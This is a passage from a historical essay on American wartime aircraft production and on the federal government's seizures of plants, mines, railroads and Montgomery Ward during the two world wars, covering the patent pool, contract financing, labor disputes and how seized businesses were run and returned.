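Barnett's count of new aircraft makers is less helpful to this side. At least 64 entered the business in 1911, but only 19 did in 1914. Most of the decline came before the Wrights' final court victory, but the pending lawsuit may already have deterred investors.

Matt Levy, then a lawyer for a technology trade group, wrote the main rebuttal, *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). Levy said that Katznelson and Howells doubted Wright-Martin ever made its $10,000 demand because they had traced the story to two government letters. He found that the *New York Times* had reported the demand on December 19, 1916, and warned that many makers might have to close. He also quoted a 1914 newspaper that described American aviation as "dormant" since the Wrights' victory. These reports show that the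 demand was real and that people in the industry were worried. But the government stepped in within weeks, before anyone could tell whether the demand would close any factories.

The best evidence that patents were a real obstacle concerns companies that had never built aircraft. The government needed the car makers, but *The 1919 Aircraft Year Book* (1919), published by the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, reports that they hesitated to accept contracts because they remembered their own patent war. The association had an interest in making the patent pool look necessary. But a car maker about to convert a factory had more reason to worry than Curtiss, who had been facing lawsuits for years. The pool also gave its members licenses before the Supreme Court's 1918 *Simon* ruling left government contractors exposed to patent suits.

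Katznelson and Howells are also right that the government used its power to lower the price. In *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they put the royalty for the Wright patent at 1 percent, although Congress treated 5 percent as fair for patents owned by enemies. The military was paying 18 percent on machine guns, according to *Patent Wars Sidebar*.

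It is harder to conclude that the owners suffered. Investors had paid an estimated $250,000 to a little over $1 million for the Wright patent, and the pool eventually brought them $2 million. Curtiss received the same amount. Together, the two companies got twice what the government would have paid under Walcott's proposal to buy them out, though they waited longer for it. Taxpayers probably covered most of the cost, since nearly all the aircraft went to the military.

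Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that low royalties also discouraged invention in the 1920s, when patenting declined. The collapse in orders after the war is a simpler explanation for the decline.

### Promises and deliveries, 1917–1918

Aircraft were still very late after the pool solved the patent problem in July 1917, which also counts against the idea of a patent blockade.

At first American officers thought they needed 3,000 airplanes. On May 24, 1917, the French government asked for 16,500 by 1918, although American companies had built only about 200 in the preceding years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On July 24, the day the association was formed, Wilson signed a law providing $640 million for aviation, the largest sum Congress had ever granted for a single purpose. The War Department had assured members of Congress that American aircraft would be at the front by May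 1918, according to the Doughboy Foundation's *American Failure*.

| | Planned by the end of 1918 | Delivered, April 1917 to November 1918 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 22,625 | 13,844 | 61% |
| Engines | 45,200 | 41,953 | 93% |

These totals make the program look better than it was, because most of the aircraft were trainers. The first squadron of American-built airplanes with American engines did not cross the German lines until August 2, 1918, according to Roads to the Great War (2022).

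The engines did better partly because car makers already knew how to build engines. J. G. Vincent of Packard and E. J. Hall of Hall-Scott designed the 12-cylinder Liberty engine in five days, starting on May 29, 1917. It was based on an experimental Packard design and produced about 400 horsepower. The car companies had built 17,935 Liberties by the end of 1918, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *WWI Production*.

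The Army decided that designing its own combat aircraft would take too long, so it chose proven European ones. Adapting them took longer than it had expected, because they did not fit the Liberty engine and their makers had not designed them for American mass production. The Army ordered 2,000 British Bristol fighters from Curtiss, but the Liberty was bigger and heavier than the original engine, so engineers had to redesign much of the airplane, according to the National Park Service's *Dayton Aviation and the First World War*. The Army eventually gave up on it. It also ordered 3,000 French SPAD fighters from Curtiss in October 1917, then canceled them in December and decided to buy fighters in France. Curtiss, the country's most experienced aircraft maker, spent much of the war preparing to build airplanes that the Army did not take.

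The British DH-4, a two-seat bomber and observation plane, was the only foreign combat design that American factories built in large numbers. The Dayton-Wright company in Ohio received a sample and reverse-engineered it to make its own production drawings. According to Balloons to Drones' *Airco DH4*, the company had built a copy by hand within three months. Building thousands took much longer because it lacked both the manufacturing knowledge and a supplier network.

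### Soldiers in the spruce forests

Airframes needed light, strong wood, and the best source was Sitka spruce from Oregon and Washington. In the summer of 1917, strikes for an eight-hour day stopped much of the logging there. That autumn the Army created the Spruce Production Division under Colonel Brice Disque. It grew to more than 25,000 soldiers, who cut trees, worked in sawmills and built railroads into the forests.

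The Army left the logging companies in private hands. Its soldiers worked in the companies' camps at civilian wages. Disque organized loggers and employers into a patriotic association that competed with the radical union behind the strikes, and in March 1918 he persuaded the employers to accept the eight-hour day. Spruce output rose severalfold.

Disque succeeded in removing one bottleneck, the supply of spruce, because the Army could provide the workers, roads and mills needed to cut it. The Army could not provide experienced aircraft engineers in the same way, because the country had so few.

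### Investigations and causes

By early 1918 newspapers were accusing the aircraft makers of fraud and even treason. The Committee on Aircraft Investigation (1918), which Wilson had appointed, reported to him in April on the late deliveries and "inherent faults in the organization". The Army's Signal Corps, whose main business was communications, had been placing the contracts, with advice from a civilian board. In May Wilson moved aircraft production from the Signal Corps to a separate bureau under John D. Ryan, a copper executive.

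Edward Deeds attracted the most suspicion. He had helped found Dayton-Wright, then sold his interest and became an officer in charge of buying aircraft. He gave his former company contracts for more than 4,000 aircraft, despite its inexperience. After a Senate committee supported the charges of favoritism, Wilson asked Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, to investigate, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts. In October 1918, Hughes reported serious mismanagement and recommended a court-martial for Deeds, but an army board later cleared him. Hughes also examined the patent pool and found nothing wrong with it.

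Companies with no ties to Deeds were late too, so favoritism cannot explain most of the delay. The industry had to grow too fast, from about 5,500 workers when planning began to 175,000 at the armistice. Those workers needed drawings, machine tools and instructors before they could build anything, and whenever the Army changed a design, it wasted some of that preparation. The physicist Joseph Ames, a member of the NACA, blamed officials for insisting on making everything in America. Buying more aircraft in France would have put squadrons at the front sooner, but French factories had limits too.

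Members of the pool increased production from 462 aircraft in the third quarter of 1917 to 4,194 in the last quarter of 1918. Within days of the armistice, the government canceled $100 million in contracts, and the industry shrank to about a tenth of its wartime size. Companies that had expanded for the war were left with factories they could not use, which gave them good reason to be cautious about expanding for another war.

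### Government factories under company managers

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Aircraft companies did not want to pay for factories that might be empty once the war ended.

If a new bomber plant costs $20 million and builds 1,000 bombers, the company can recover the cost by adding $20,000 to the price of each. If peace comes after 200, it has to add $100,000 to each, and no company could know in advance how much to add.

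The federal government paid for most of the expansion of aircraft manufacturing during the Second World War, through the armed services and the Defense Plant Corporation, an agency created in August 1940. The corporation built or bought factories and machine tools and leased them to companies, often for a nominal rent. The company hired the workers and ran production, and usually had an option to buy the plant after the war.

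This arrangement was almost the reverse of a seizure, since the government owned the plant and the company ran it. The government took on the financial risk of ownership but did not have to find people who knew how to build bombers.

Even so, new factories took time to become productive. Ford's huge government-financed plant at Willow Run, Michigan, delivered few complete B-24 bombers in 1942, but at its peak in 1944 it produced more than 400 a month.

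Congress also made contracts easier to accept. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* explains that a June 1940 law let the government advance companies up to 30 percent of a contract's cost to buy land and equipment. The law also removed the competitive bidding requirement for certain items. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought a capitalist country had to "let business make money out of the process." Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) quotes him and reports that after-tax corporate profits more than doubled, even adjusted for inflation. Congress later let the government renegotiate contracts that had proved too generous.

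### One bomber from three companies

Boeing designed the B-17, a four-engine bomber, but could not build enough of them. In 1941 the Army arranged for two competitors to build it too: Douglas in Long Beach, California, and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, in nearby Burbank. The three companies set up a joint committee to exchange drawings, coordinate tooling and agree on changes.

| Company | B-17s built |
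|---|---|
| Boeing | 6,981 |
| Douglas | 3,000 |
| Vega | 2,750 |
| Total | 12,731 |

Douglas and Vega built 45 percent of all B-17s. The government could have ordered companies to share designs in 1917 as well, under the terms of the patent pool. But Dayton-Wright had to work out how to build the DH-4 from a sample whose designers were in Britain, whereas Douglas and Vega could learn from engineers at Boeing, which was already making the bomber. A patent license does not provide the drawings, tools and experience a manufacturer needs.

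### Dividing the aluminum

Once the factories were built, they competed for the same metals. Early in the war, officials gave important contracts high priority ratings, but they approved more top-rated orders than the mills could fill, so high ratings lost much of their value, as priority tags had on the railroads in 1917.

The War Production Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943 to allocate steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter the Board estimated the supply and divided it among the Army, the Navy and other agencies. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs on to subcontractors. If the agencies asked for 130 million pounds of aluminum and the mills could produce only 100 million, the agencies had to cut their programs before the factories started work. Before the plan, a manufacturer might have started 130 airplanes and run out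 of metal after finishing 100, leaving the rest of its aluminum tied up in incomplete ones.

Allotting aluminum gave the government great influence over a company's output without putting an official in its boardroom. A company that lost its allotment could not build airplanes, whoever owned the factory.

### Why the second program did better

American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and more than 96,000 in 1944. Bokel and Clark put the total for the war years at more than 231,000, while counts that start in 1940 reach about 300,000. The United States sent 34,500 of them to its allies.

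Time accounts for a large part of the difference. The United States fought in the First World War for 19 months. In December 1941, 19 months after Roosevelt's speech, yearly output was still less than half of the 50,000 aircraft he had wanted. If the war had ended then, his program might also have been judged a failure. But it had started before the country entered the war, and it had until 1945 to increase production.

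The industry was also much better prepared than in 1917, when the Army had to choose foreign aircraft, adapt them to a new engine and create most of an industry at the same time. British and French orders had begun to expand it before Roosevelt's speech, and it had good designs of its own, including the B-17. From 1938 the government had also placed small "educational orders" to teach companies how to make complicated military equipment.

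Better organization helped too, but Gropman warns against a nostalgic view of it. The government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to put its final supervising agency in place, and Gropman believes better management could have produced more weapons sooner. The country also had advantages that no planner had created: abundant raw materials, millions of unemployed workers, and oceans that protected its factories from bombing.

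The U.S. government seized a few aircraft factories, after a strike at North American Aviation in 1941 and over poor management at Brewster Aeronautical in 1942. Britain went further and nationalized Short Brothers and the jet engine company Power Jets. Most American aircraft makers kept their own managers throughout the war and accepted government direction because it came with factories, metal and profitable orders.

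## Why Washington seized plants, mines and railroads, 1941–1945

During the Second World War, the federal government seized businesses mainly because of labor disputes. It made about 60 seizures between June 1941, when it took over a California aircraft factory, and the Japanese surrender in August 1945. One seizure covered some 3,300 coal mines and another covered 565 railroads, but most involved a single company. Some strikes ended within days of a seizure, while others continued until the government sent troops or gave the strikers a better deal.

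### Four factories in 1918

The government had seized a few factories for similar reasons near the end of the First World War. Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, had fired workers for breaking contracts that barred them from joining a union. The National War Labor Board, which Wilson had created in 1918 to settle labor disputes, clashed with the company over reinstating them. That September, Wilson had the War Department seize the factory, as Hanna recounts.

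The Army's Ordnance Department ran Smith & Wesson's factory through the National Operating Corporation, a federally owned Delaware company. This kept the workers outside the civil service rules and made the plant easier to finance. Smith & Wesson could earn a profit of only $1. It got the factory back in early 1919, received 30 percent of the compensation it had claimed, and did not appeal.

The National Operating Corporation also ran the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, a fuse maker that had told the government it was about to close for lack of money. Liberty Ordnance in Connecticut and Mosler Safe in Ohio would not or could not make what the Army needed at a reasonable price. The government seized both, hired other private companies to run them and supplied the capital.

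Officials faced all these problems again in the 1940s. They also dealt with companies that were willing to produce but whose workers had gone on strike.

### How many seizures, and why

Hanna lists 64 seizures from 1941 through 1945, including four after the Japanese surrender. The War Department carried out 29 of them and the Navy 14. The table shows the number of seizures that began each year alongside the number of new strikes reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

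| Year | New strikes | Seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 4,444 | 4 |
| 1942 | 2,812 | 6 |
| 1943 | 3,752 | 9 |
| 1944 | 5,056 | 21 |
| 1945 | 4,760 | 24 |

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, union and business leaders promised Roosevelt that there would be no strikes or lockouts during the war. He revived the National War Labor Board early in 1942 to settle disputes, and strikes fell by more than a third that year. Most union leaders kept the promise, but as living costs rose, more of their members went on strike without permission.

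Seizures do not seem to have discouraged strikes elsewhere, though more strikes also led to more seizures. In *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official Army history, Fairchild and Grossman (1959) concluded that seizure was better at keeping particular plants running than at preventing strikes from spreading.

Lawfare counts more than four dozen wartime seizures in labor disputes. If that count is comparable with Hanna's, at most about a quarter of the seizures had other causes.

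In many of these disputes, a strike had stopped work that the armed forces needed. In others, an employer had defied the National War Labor Board. The board's orders were not legally binding, so the president used seizure to enforce them. In August 1942 the board ordered the S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston, which made artillery shells, to accept arbitration and a rule requiring union members to stay in the union. When the company refused, Roosevelt had the Army take over its plants. The workers had not gone on strike, and the shell plant was in full production when the Army arrived. The best-known employer to defy the board was the department store chain Montgomery Ward.

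Unions sometimes defied the board too. In November 1943 the Army seized 13 leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, after a breakaway union ignored an order to return to work. The tanneries processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. An official in the Army's labor branch wrote that the government "doesn't care about the production of these plants as such", but had to show that nobody could ignore the board. The War Department made 25 seizures between November 1943 and July 1945, and objected to being assigned 10 of them.

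A smaller group of seizures arose from poor management, as at Brewster Aeronautical in 1942. In *Executive Order 9416*, Roosevelt (1944) ordered the Navy to take over York Safe & Lock, a Pennsylvania weapons contractor, so that its plants "may be effectively operated". The government had already supplied York with extensive facilities for its contracts.

Some seizures had more than one cause. Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker, was losing production to strikes in 1941, largely because its managers refused to accept that the workers had chosen a union. When the Army seized the company that October, it was both restoring production and punishing an employer.

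### North American Aviation, June 1941

In November 1940 the United Automobile Workers won a raise from Vultee Aircraft in Los Angeles after a 12-day strike, then made demands on other aircraft makers in southern California. An Army officer had tried to mediate at Vultee, but did so badly that the War Department called him back to Washington. After that the department left negotiations to civilian agencies. In March 1941 Roosevelt created the National Defense Mediation Board to handle disputes in defense industries.

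The union's next big target was North American Aviation in Inglewood, which made about a fifth of the country's military aircraft. The workers wanted a general wage increase. Talks broke down in late May, and the workers went on strike in early June while the mediation board was still considering the case, according to *1941 labor arbitration* (2013).

On June 9, six months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over the factory. Soldiers broke up the picket line. Within three days employment and production had returned to normal, and the Army gave the factory back after three weeks.

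This is the strongest early case for seizure, but it is hard to tell how much the legal change of control mattered, because soldiers arrived at the same time. Many officials, including Secretary of War Henry Stimson, believed that Communists were leading some of the worst strikes to sabotage the defense program. That belief made them more willing to use force in a dispute that, for most of the workers, was about pay.

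The legal basis for seizing North American was uncertain. The 1916 law on factory seizures was aimed at owners who refused government orders, and North American's owners had not done so. The draft law of 1940 also contained a seizure clause, and officials disagreed over which law applied. In his order, Roosevelt cited the "unlimited national emergency" he had declared in May, and so relied largely on his own powers as president. In June, Senator Tom Connally of Texas proposed giving the president explicit power to seize a defense plant shut by a strike or lockout, but Congress did not grant that power until 1943.

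In 1952 President Truman's lawyers cited the 1941 North American seizure as their chief precedent for seizing the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, wrote in his opinion in the Supreme Court's steel case that the two seizures differed so much that the earlier one was not a precedent at all.

### The coal mines, 1943

In the spring of 1943, the United Mine Workers and its president, John L. Lewis, asked the owners of the bituminous coal mines for regular hours, higher wages, and pay for time spent traveling underground to the coal. The owners refused, and about 500,000 miners went on strike. On May 1 Roosevelt ordered Interior Secretary Harold Ickes to take over the roughly 3,300 mines where work had stopped.

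The next day Roosevelt told the miners in a speech that he would do nothing to weaken their union rights. Less than a month later, the National War Labor Board rejected most of their demands, and they went on strike again, this time in mines the government controlled.

The seizure had changed little that mattered to miners. The Pewee company's president still gave the orders at its mine, and the miners were still waiting for a better contract. The Army could guard mines but could not replace half a million miners. The coal industry lost more than nine million worker-days to strikes in 1943.

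The government had returned many of the mines by late October, but new strikes led Roosevelt to order another seizure in November. The union soon signed a provisional agreement covering the mines under government control, and the board approved it the following May. The miners won most of their demands, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The better terms probably did more than the seizure to end the dispute, though the seizure may have made them easier to agree on by putting the government in the employer's place.

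### The War Labor Disputes Act

The coal strikes persuaded Congress to put the seizure power into law. On June 25, 1943, it passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also known as the Smith–Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto.

Congress authorized the president to seize a plant important to the war effort if a strike had shut it down. Anyone who encouraged, directed or paid for a strike in a seized plant faced a fine or imprisonment, but workers who only stopped working did not. In other plants, a union had to give 30 days' notice of a strike, after which the government had to hold a secret ballot of the workers. Congress also gave the National War Labor Board a legal basis and barred unions from contributing to federal election campaigns.

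Roosevelt already had much of the authority he needed to make seizures, and he thought the new rules would do harm. In his veto message he warned that the bill would "stimulate labor unrest and give Government sanction to strike agitations". The unions similarly objected that Congress was giving them a legal procedure for striking when they had promised not to strike at all.

The War Department changed its mind during the debate. In May its leaders feared that criminal penalties would undermine the no-strike promise. On June 17 Stimson and the secretary of the navy endorsed the bill, saying that the coal strike had changed the situation.

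The act removed most of the doubt about the president's authority to seize a plant because of a strike. John Ohly, who wrote the War Department's history of its seizures, believed the act made them practically safe from legal challenge. It also let the government prosecute people who kept a strike going after a seizure. The coal strikes that autumn only partly tested this threat, because many of the mines were back with their owners by then. The railroads and the Philadelphia transit system provide better evidence of its effect.

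### Three weeks in charge of the railroads

In December 1943 the railroads faced a national strike over wages that could have begun on December 30. Roosevelt tried to mediate in person, then ordered the Army to take over the railroads before that date.

McAdoo had completely reorganized the railroads in 1918 and made his managers resign from their companies. The Army instead commissioned railroad presidents as colonels, put them in charge of seven regions and brought in two union representatives as consultants. The workers got a raise, but little else changed, so this was a token seizure on a national scale. The government returned the railroads on January 18, 1944.

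The strike never happened, so the seizure achieved its immediate purpose. The new penalties may have helped, since union leaders would have been calling a strike against the government. But if the government had refused any raise, it would have had to run 565 railroads with workers still angry about their pay. The raise allowed the Army to leave after three weeks.

### Philadelphia, August 1944

The Philadelphia Transportation Company ran the city's streetcars, buses and subway trains, which carried up to 1.5 million people a day. It employed about 11,000 people but gave Black workers only shop jobs and did not let them operate vehicles.

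In 1941 Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defense industries and the federal government, and set up the Fair Employment Practices Committee to enforce the ban. In 1943 the committee ordered the Philadelphia company to stop discriminating. The company held out until the following year. According to Hanna, it gave in after the War Manpower Commission, which allocated wartime labor, said it would cut off companies that disobeyed the committee.

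On August 1, the day the first Black operators were due to start, many white employees went on strike, encouraged by an independent union that was losing ground to a rival, the Transport Workers Union. The strike soon disrupted war plants, whose workers depended on the transit system, and local leaders feared a race riot. Officials from the National War Labor Board and leaders of the rival union's national federation tried and failed to end the strike.

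Roosevelt signed a seizure order on August 3, but the strikers stayed out for several more days. The government then sent in troops, including soldiers trained to operate transit vehicles, and brought in buses from outside the city. It threatened to fire the strikers and use the War Manpower Commission to keep them from getting other jobs. It also arrested the strike's leaders under the War Labor Disputes Act.

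The strike collapsed, and the company resumed training Black operators under Army supervision. The Transport Workers Union quickly negotiated a contract that the workers supported. The Army handed the system back on August 17.

The strikers demanded that the government abandon its own order against discrimination, so Roosevelt could not settle the strike with a concession as he had on the railroads. The seizure order alone did not end the strike, but it made leading or encouraging the strike a crime and put the Army in charge of the vehicles, so soldiers could run them while the strikers stayed home.

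### When a seizure was enough

In some smaller disputes, workers returned almost as soon as the government took over. Striking tannery workers in Salem ignored a personal appeal from Roosevelt, but 82 percent of the workforce turned up when the tanneries reopened two days after the Army took possession. They returned without any guarantee that the union would win its demand to reinstate two men who had lost their jobs before the strike. The National War Labor Board did not order the reinstatement until January.

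The same happened at Cleveland Graphite Bronze in Ohio, which reopened under Army control on September 6, 1944. The Army left after two months, when it judged the company and the union could work together again. Federal conciliators later decided the original grievance in the company's favor, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*.

The Salem and Cleveland strikers could return to work for the government without appearing to surrender to their employer. That may be why a change of legal status mattered to them even when their daily work stayed the same. But most wartime strikes were small and few lasted more than a week, so some that ended after a seizure would have ended within days anyway.

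The threat of seizure could also be enough to win concessions, especially from an owner. In July 1941 Western Cartridge, an Illinois company that made scarce small-arms ammunition, was refusing to accept a federal ruling on its union. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the Army's chief of ordnance to prepare to take over the plant. By the end of the month, the company had conceded enough to avert a strike. Owners had more to lose from a seizure than workers, who would usually keep their jobs and might even get a better contract.

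A strike that autumn in coal mines owned by steel companies ended without a seizure. The miners wanted everyone in the mines to be required to join the union. When the mediation board voted against them, its members from their union federation resigned, and the board practically stopped functioning. The War Department was debating an elaborate plan to send troops and run the mines when Roosevelt persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. On December 7, 1941, the arbitrators ruled for the miners. Arbitration was quicker and cheaper than occupying the coalfields, but it taught the miners that they could win by holding out against a federal board.

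The government could also threaten workers with the draft. In one seizure order, Roosevelt instructed the draft system, the War Manpower Commission and the Justice Department to help the Army. But drafting a skilled worker took him away from the factory that needed him. In December 1944, James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, ordered the draft boards to call up men under 38 who had left essential jobs without permission. The Army took more than 12,000 men under this policy. Few were fit for service, and the Army never sent any back to war industry, although this had been the plan. Some officials believed the threat kept other workers from leaving, but about 300,000 people still left the most critical war jobs in the first two months of 1945 to look for peacetime work.

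## How seized plants were run, paid for and returned

A seizure order put an Army or Navy officer in charge of a business he might know little about. He usually asked the existing managers to keep running it, and the government left within weeks or months. If the owners refused to cooperate, the government had to run the business itself or find another company to do it. S. A. Woods, the Boston shell maker, stayed under government control for three years.

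### From the order to the handover

*Industrialists in Olive Drab*, Ohly's study of the seizures for the War Department, was a main source for the Army's official history by Fairchild and Grossman. Together, the two works describe a fairly regular procedure.

A seizure began with an order from the president. In *Executive Order 9496*, Roosevelt (1944) told the secretary of war to take over Willys-Overland Motors and seven other companies in Toledo, Ohio. Roosevelt first declared, as the War Labor Disputes Act required, that a labor dispute had interrupted production and would harm the war effort. The secretary could then take the plants and any other assets used to run them, hire workers, sell the products and exercise the companies' contractual rights. He had to let the managers keep running the plants "to the maximum degree possible".

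The officer then took possession and gave notice. At S. A. Woods, he read his orders aloud at the main gate, and soldiers nailed a copy of the president's order to the factory wall, according to HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*. The Interior Department printed a poster to give notice at the coal mines in 1943.

The government paid the wages and bills at some seized plants with its own money and at others with the company's. When Interior Secretary Ickes took the coal mines, he claimed the companies' funds along with their property. Army guidance recommended leaving a plant at the end of a shift if the government had been paying, and during a shift if the company had. Leaving between shifts probably made it easier to divide the payroll.

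The workers' pay and conditions took more effort. The 1943 act required the government to keep the existing terms unless they broke federal law or seriously limited production. Only the National War Labor Board could change them, so the Army officer in charge had to find out what the terms were and apply any order the board had issued. The board wrote its orders in general language because it expected the company and the union to agree on the details. When they could not agree, the officer had to work out what the order meant for each job or ask the board for instructions.

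Managers and unions each tried to use the Army against the other. After a strike, managers saw a chance to punish its leaders, tighten discipline and weaken the union. When an owner had defied the board, the union hoped to get rid of unfriendly supervisors and win concessions it had failed to get by bargaining. The Army sometimes required managers to clear any serious punishment with its officers, but it usually dropped this rule after the first few days.

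The act required the government to return a plant within 60 days after the plant regained its earlier productive efficiency. Before leaving, the Army's labor officer tried to settle outstanding grievances and get the two sides to sign a contract. He also met the union's leaders and urged them to keep the peace.

The 60-day test suited plants where a strike had cut output. It was harder to apply where production had never stopped and the government held the plant to enforce an order.

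### Token seizures and full operation

In most seizures, the company cooperated and ran the plant as the Army's agent. Cooperation depended mainly on whom the government was acting against. When workers had defied the government, managers usually wanted them back at work and so had good reason to help, but an owner who had defied the board could cooperate only by carrying out the order he had refused.

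Ken-Rad, which made radio tubes in Kentucky and Indiana and employed about 5,000 people, had rejected a wage order from the board. After the Army took over its plants in April 1944, the company sued Colonel Carroll Badeau, the officer in charge. By the end of the case, it seemed to have no serious objection to the Army using its plants, provided the Army did not pay the higher wages and back pay. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky rejected that distinction in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), reasoning that if the president had authority to take the plants, he could also decide the terms on which they would run.

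The government could also try to replace the managers. At Air Associates, the aircraft parts maker seized on October 31, 1941, the Army took direct charge of production and urged the directors to remove the managers who had fought the union. It also made advance payments on its contracts, because the company's finances were so weak that it might not have been able to afford a raise. But the Army stayed out of the wage negotiations, since it wanted both sides to see it as impartial and would not have to live with the result. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, and the Army left three days later.

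Within three months Air Associates had fallen behind on production again. Production improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The managers the Army had removed were bad at dealing with the union but apparently better than their replacements at making aircraft parts.

### S. A. Woods, 1942–1945

S. A. Woods made woodworking machinery and electric motors as well as shells. Its president, Harry Dodge, thought the board's order was illegal and invited the board to sue the company so that judges could decide. The board declined. Shortly before 8 p.m. on August 19, 1942, Major Ralph Gow, a former production manager, arrived with about 200 military police.

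Dodge offered to cooperate if the Army took only the shell plant, and promised to resist by every means available if it took the others. Gow did not yet know how closely the plants depended on each other, so he took the shell plant and the company's records, and Army staff began auditing the books. The next day the War Department took the other plants too. Dodge called this "punitive", and a day later Gow made him and the vice president leave.

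The Army now had to do everything a cooperative management would have done for it. It paid the workers, reassured suppliers and customers, arranged insurance and put Gow's name on the company's invoices. Ohly, whom HUB History quotes, wrote that officials expected a long fight and suspected the company was preparing to sue for damages.

The Army also doubted that it could legally carry out the order it had come to enforce. It was unclear whether the government could require people on a federal payroll to stay in a union, or use federal money to pay a back-dated raise the company had agreed to. Replacing the managers, as had been done at Air Associates, would not work because Dodge and his vice president owned a controlling interest.

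The War Department solved this by finding another private employer. It used its power of condemnation to obtain a lease on the property, and in October it brought in the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery. Murray rented the buildings and equipment, received shell contracts like those Woods had held, and signed a union contract with the terms Dodge had rejected. The troops left that month.

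The Army kept Murray running the plants after it no longer needed their shells, which it could eventually buy elsewhere for less. The lumber industry needed Woods's machinery and spare parts, and Murray was reluctant to make them without the more profitable shell contracts. If Murray left, the plants would go back to Dodge and the workers would probably strike. The Army therefore kept buying the shells until after Germany surrendered. It returned the plants at the end of August 1945, and Woods eventually won $889,743.73 from the government in federal court. The War Department never again hired an outside company to run a seized plant.

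### Brewster Aeronautical, 1942–1944

Brewster had orders for naval aircraft worth nearly $110 million and a new $8 million assembly plant at Johnsville, Pennsylvania, which it leased from the federal Defense Plant Corporation for $1 a year. The company was supposed to start delivering a new dive bomber, the Buccaneer, by mid-February 1942. By April it had not delivered one, and Roosevelt told the Navy to take over.

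People disagreed about the cause, according to a history by NADC, the Navy research center that later occupied the Johnsville plant. A senator blamed slowdowns by the workers, and managers blamed late parts and the Navy's frequent design changes. A Philadelphia newspaper reported that three men had used outside companies to take $5.5 million from Brewster's parts purchases and exports in less than two years, while Brewster's shareholders had received $290,000 in dividends.

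The Navy installed a new board under an experienced aircraft engineer and handed the company back after about a month. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Under Private Operation* (1942) reported Roosevelt's reason for returning it, that private managers would now run the plants consistently with the war effort. Production had not yet recovered, so he was relying on a prediction about the new managers.

The prediction was wrong. Brewster was still behind schedule in May 1943, when the Navy persuaded the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser to take charge. That August a dispute over the plant's guards led to a four-day strike. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating war production, found that 24 aircraft engines had sat unused for a month because the company lacked the bolts to mount them.

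Kaiser did better. A local newspaper credited his changes with raising production by 350 percent and cutting the labor needed for each airplane from 32,000 hours to 13,000. Time reported in 1944 that the company was making money after two years of losses, as shareholders met to elect their seventh management in three years. But Brewster's airplanes still cost more than those of the two other companies building the Corsair, a Navy fighter. In May 1944 the Navy needed fewer fighters and canceled the rest of Brewster's contract, which was almost all the work the company had. The Navy then took the Johnsville plant for its own use.

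Brewster built 771 of its new dive bombers, including the British version, but there is no record that any flew in combat, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Historic Aircraft's Lackluster Performance, Part II* (2017). The seizure had let the Navy replace the directors quickly. Fixing the parts supply, labor relations and the factory itself took far longer than a month, and the Navy left that work to a series of private managers.

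### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

Montgomery Ward sold goods by mail and through about 600 stores, and had 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. Early in 1944 he refused to keep dealing with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse, arguing that it no longer represented most of the workers. The War Labor Board told him to extend the union's contract until the workers could vote. He refused, and they went on strike on April 12.

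Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to seize the Chicago properties, but it soon called for soldiers. Secretary of War Stimson had objected that the Army should not serve as shop clerks. On April 27 Avery refused to leave his chair, so Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered soldiers to remove him. Newspapers across the country ran a front-page photograph of two soldiers carrying Avery, nearly 70 and with his arms folded, out of the building (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*).

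In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. It was also not very effective, because Avery could still manage most of the company's business by telephone. The government left after less than two weeks, as soon as the workers had voted to keep the union. Avery then refused to renew the old contract.

More strikes followed, and on December 28 the Army seized Ward properties in nine cities. The War Department had argued that soldiers should not run a mail-order business, but the Commerce Department's failure in the spring weakened its case. This time the Army took the company's records, fired store managers and other senior supervisors who would not cooperate, and seized other properties the business depended on. It also gave the unions individual wage data that Avery had withheld.

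Avery's lawyers argued that the 1943 act covered plants that made or mined things, while Ward mostly sold them. Biddle answered that Ward had called itself essential to the war when it wanted scarce materials, and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings that way. A district judge ruled against the government but let the Army stay during the appeal, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The appeals court reversed the ruling in June, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods.

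For those five months the Army had done very little about the unions' main demands because it was afraid of harming its case, and the workers grew bitter about the delay. Most of the demands were in effect by October 18, when the government returned the properties at one minute before midnight. The government's reply to Avery's appeal was due at the Supreme Court the next day. The justices threw out the appeals court's ruling because the dispute was over, so they never decided whether the seizure had been legal. Truman's lawyers reused many of the government's arguments in the steel case of 1952.

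### Who bore the profits and losses

In some seizures, such as Ken-Rad, the government ran the plant and paid its bills with public money. In a token seizure, the company's managers kept spending the company's money, so it was less clear what the government owed the owner. In the Pewee coal case of 1951, the Supreme Court held the government liable even for a token seizure, but the owner recovered only the small part of its loss caused by government operation.

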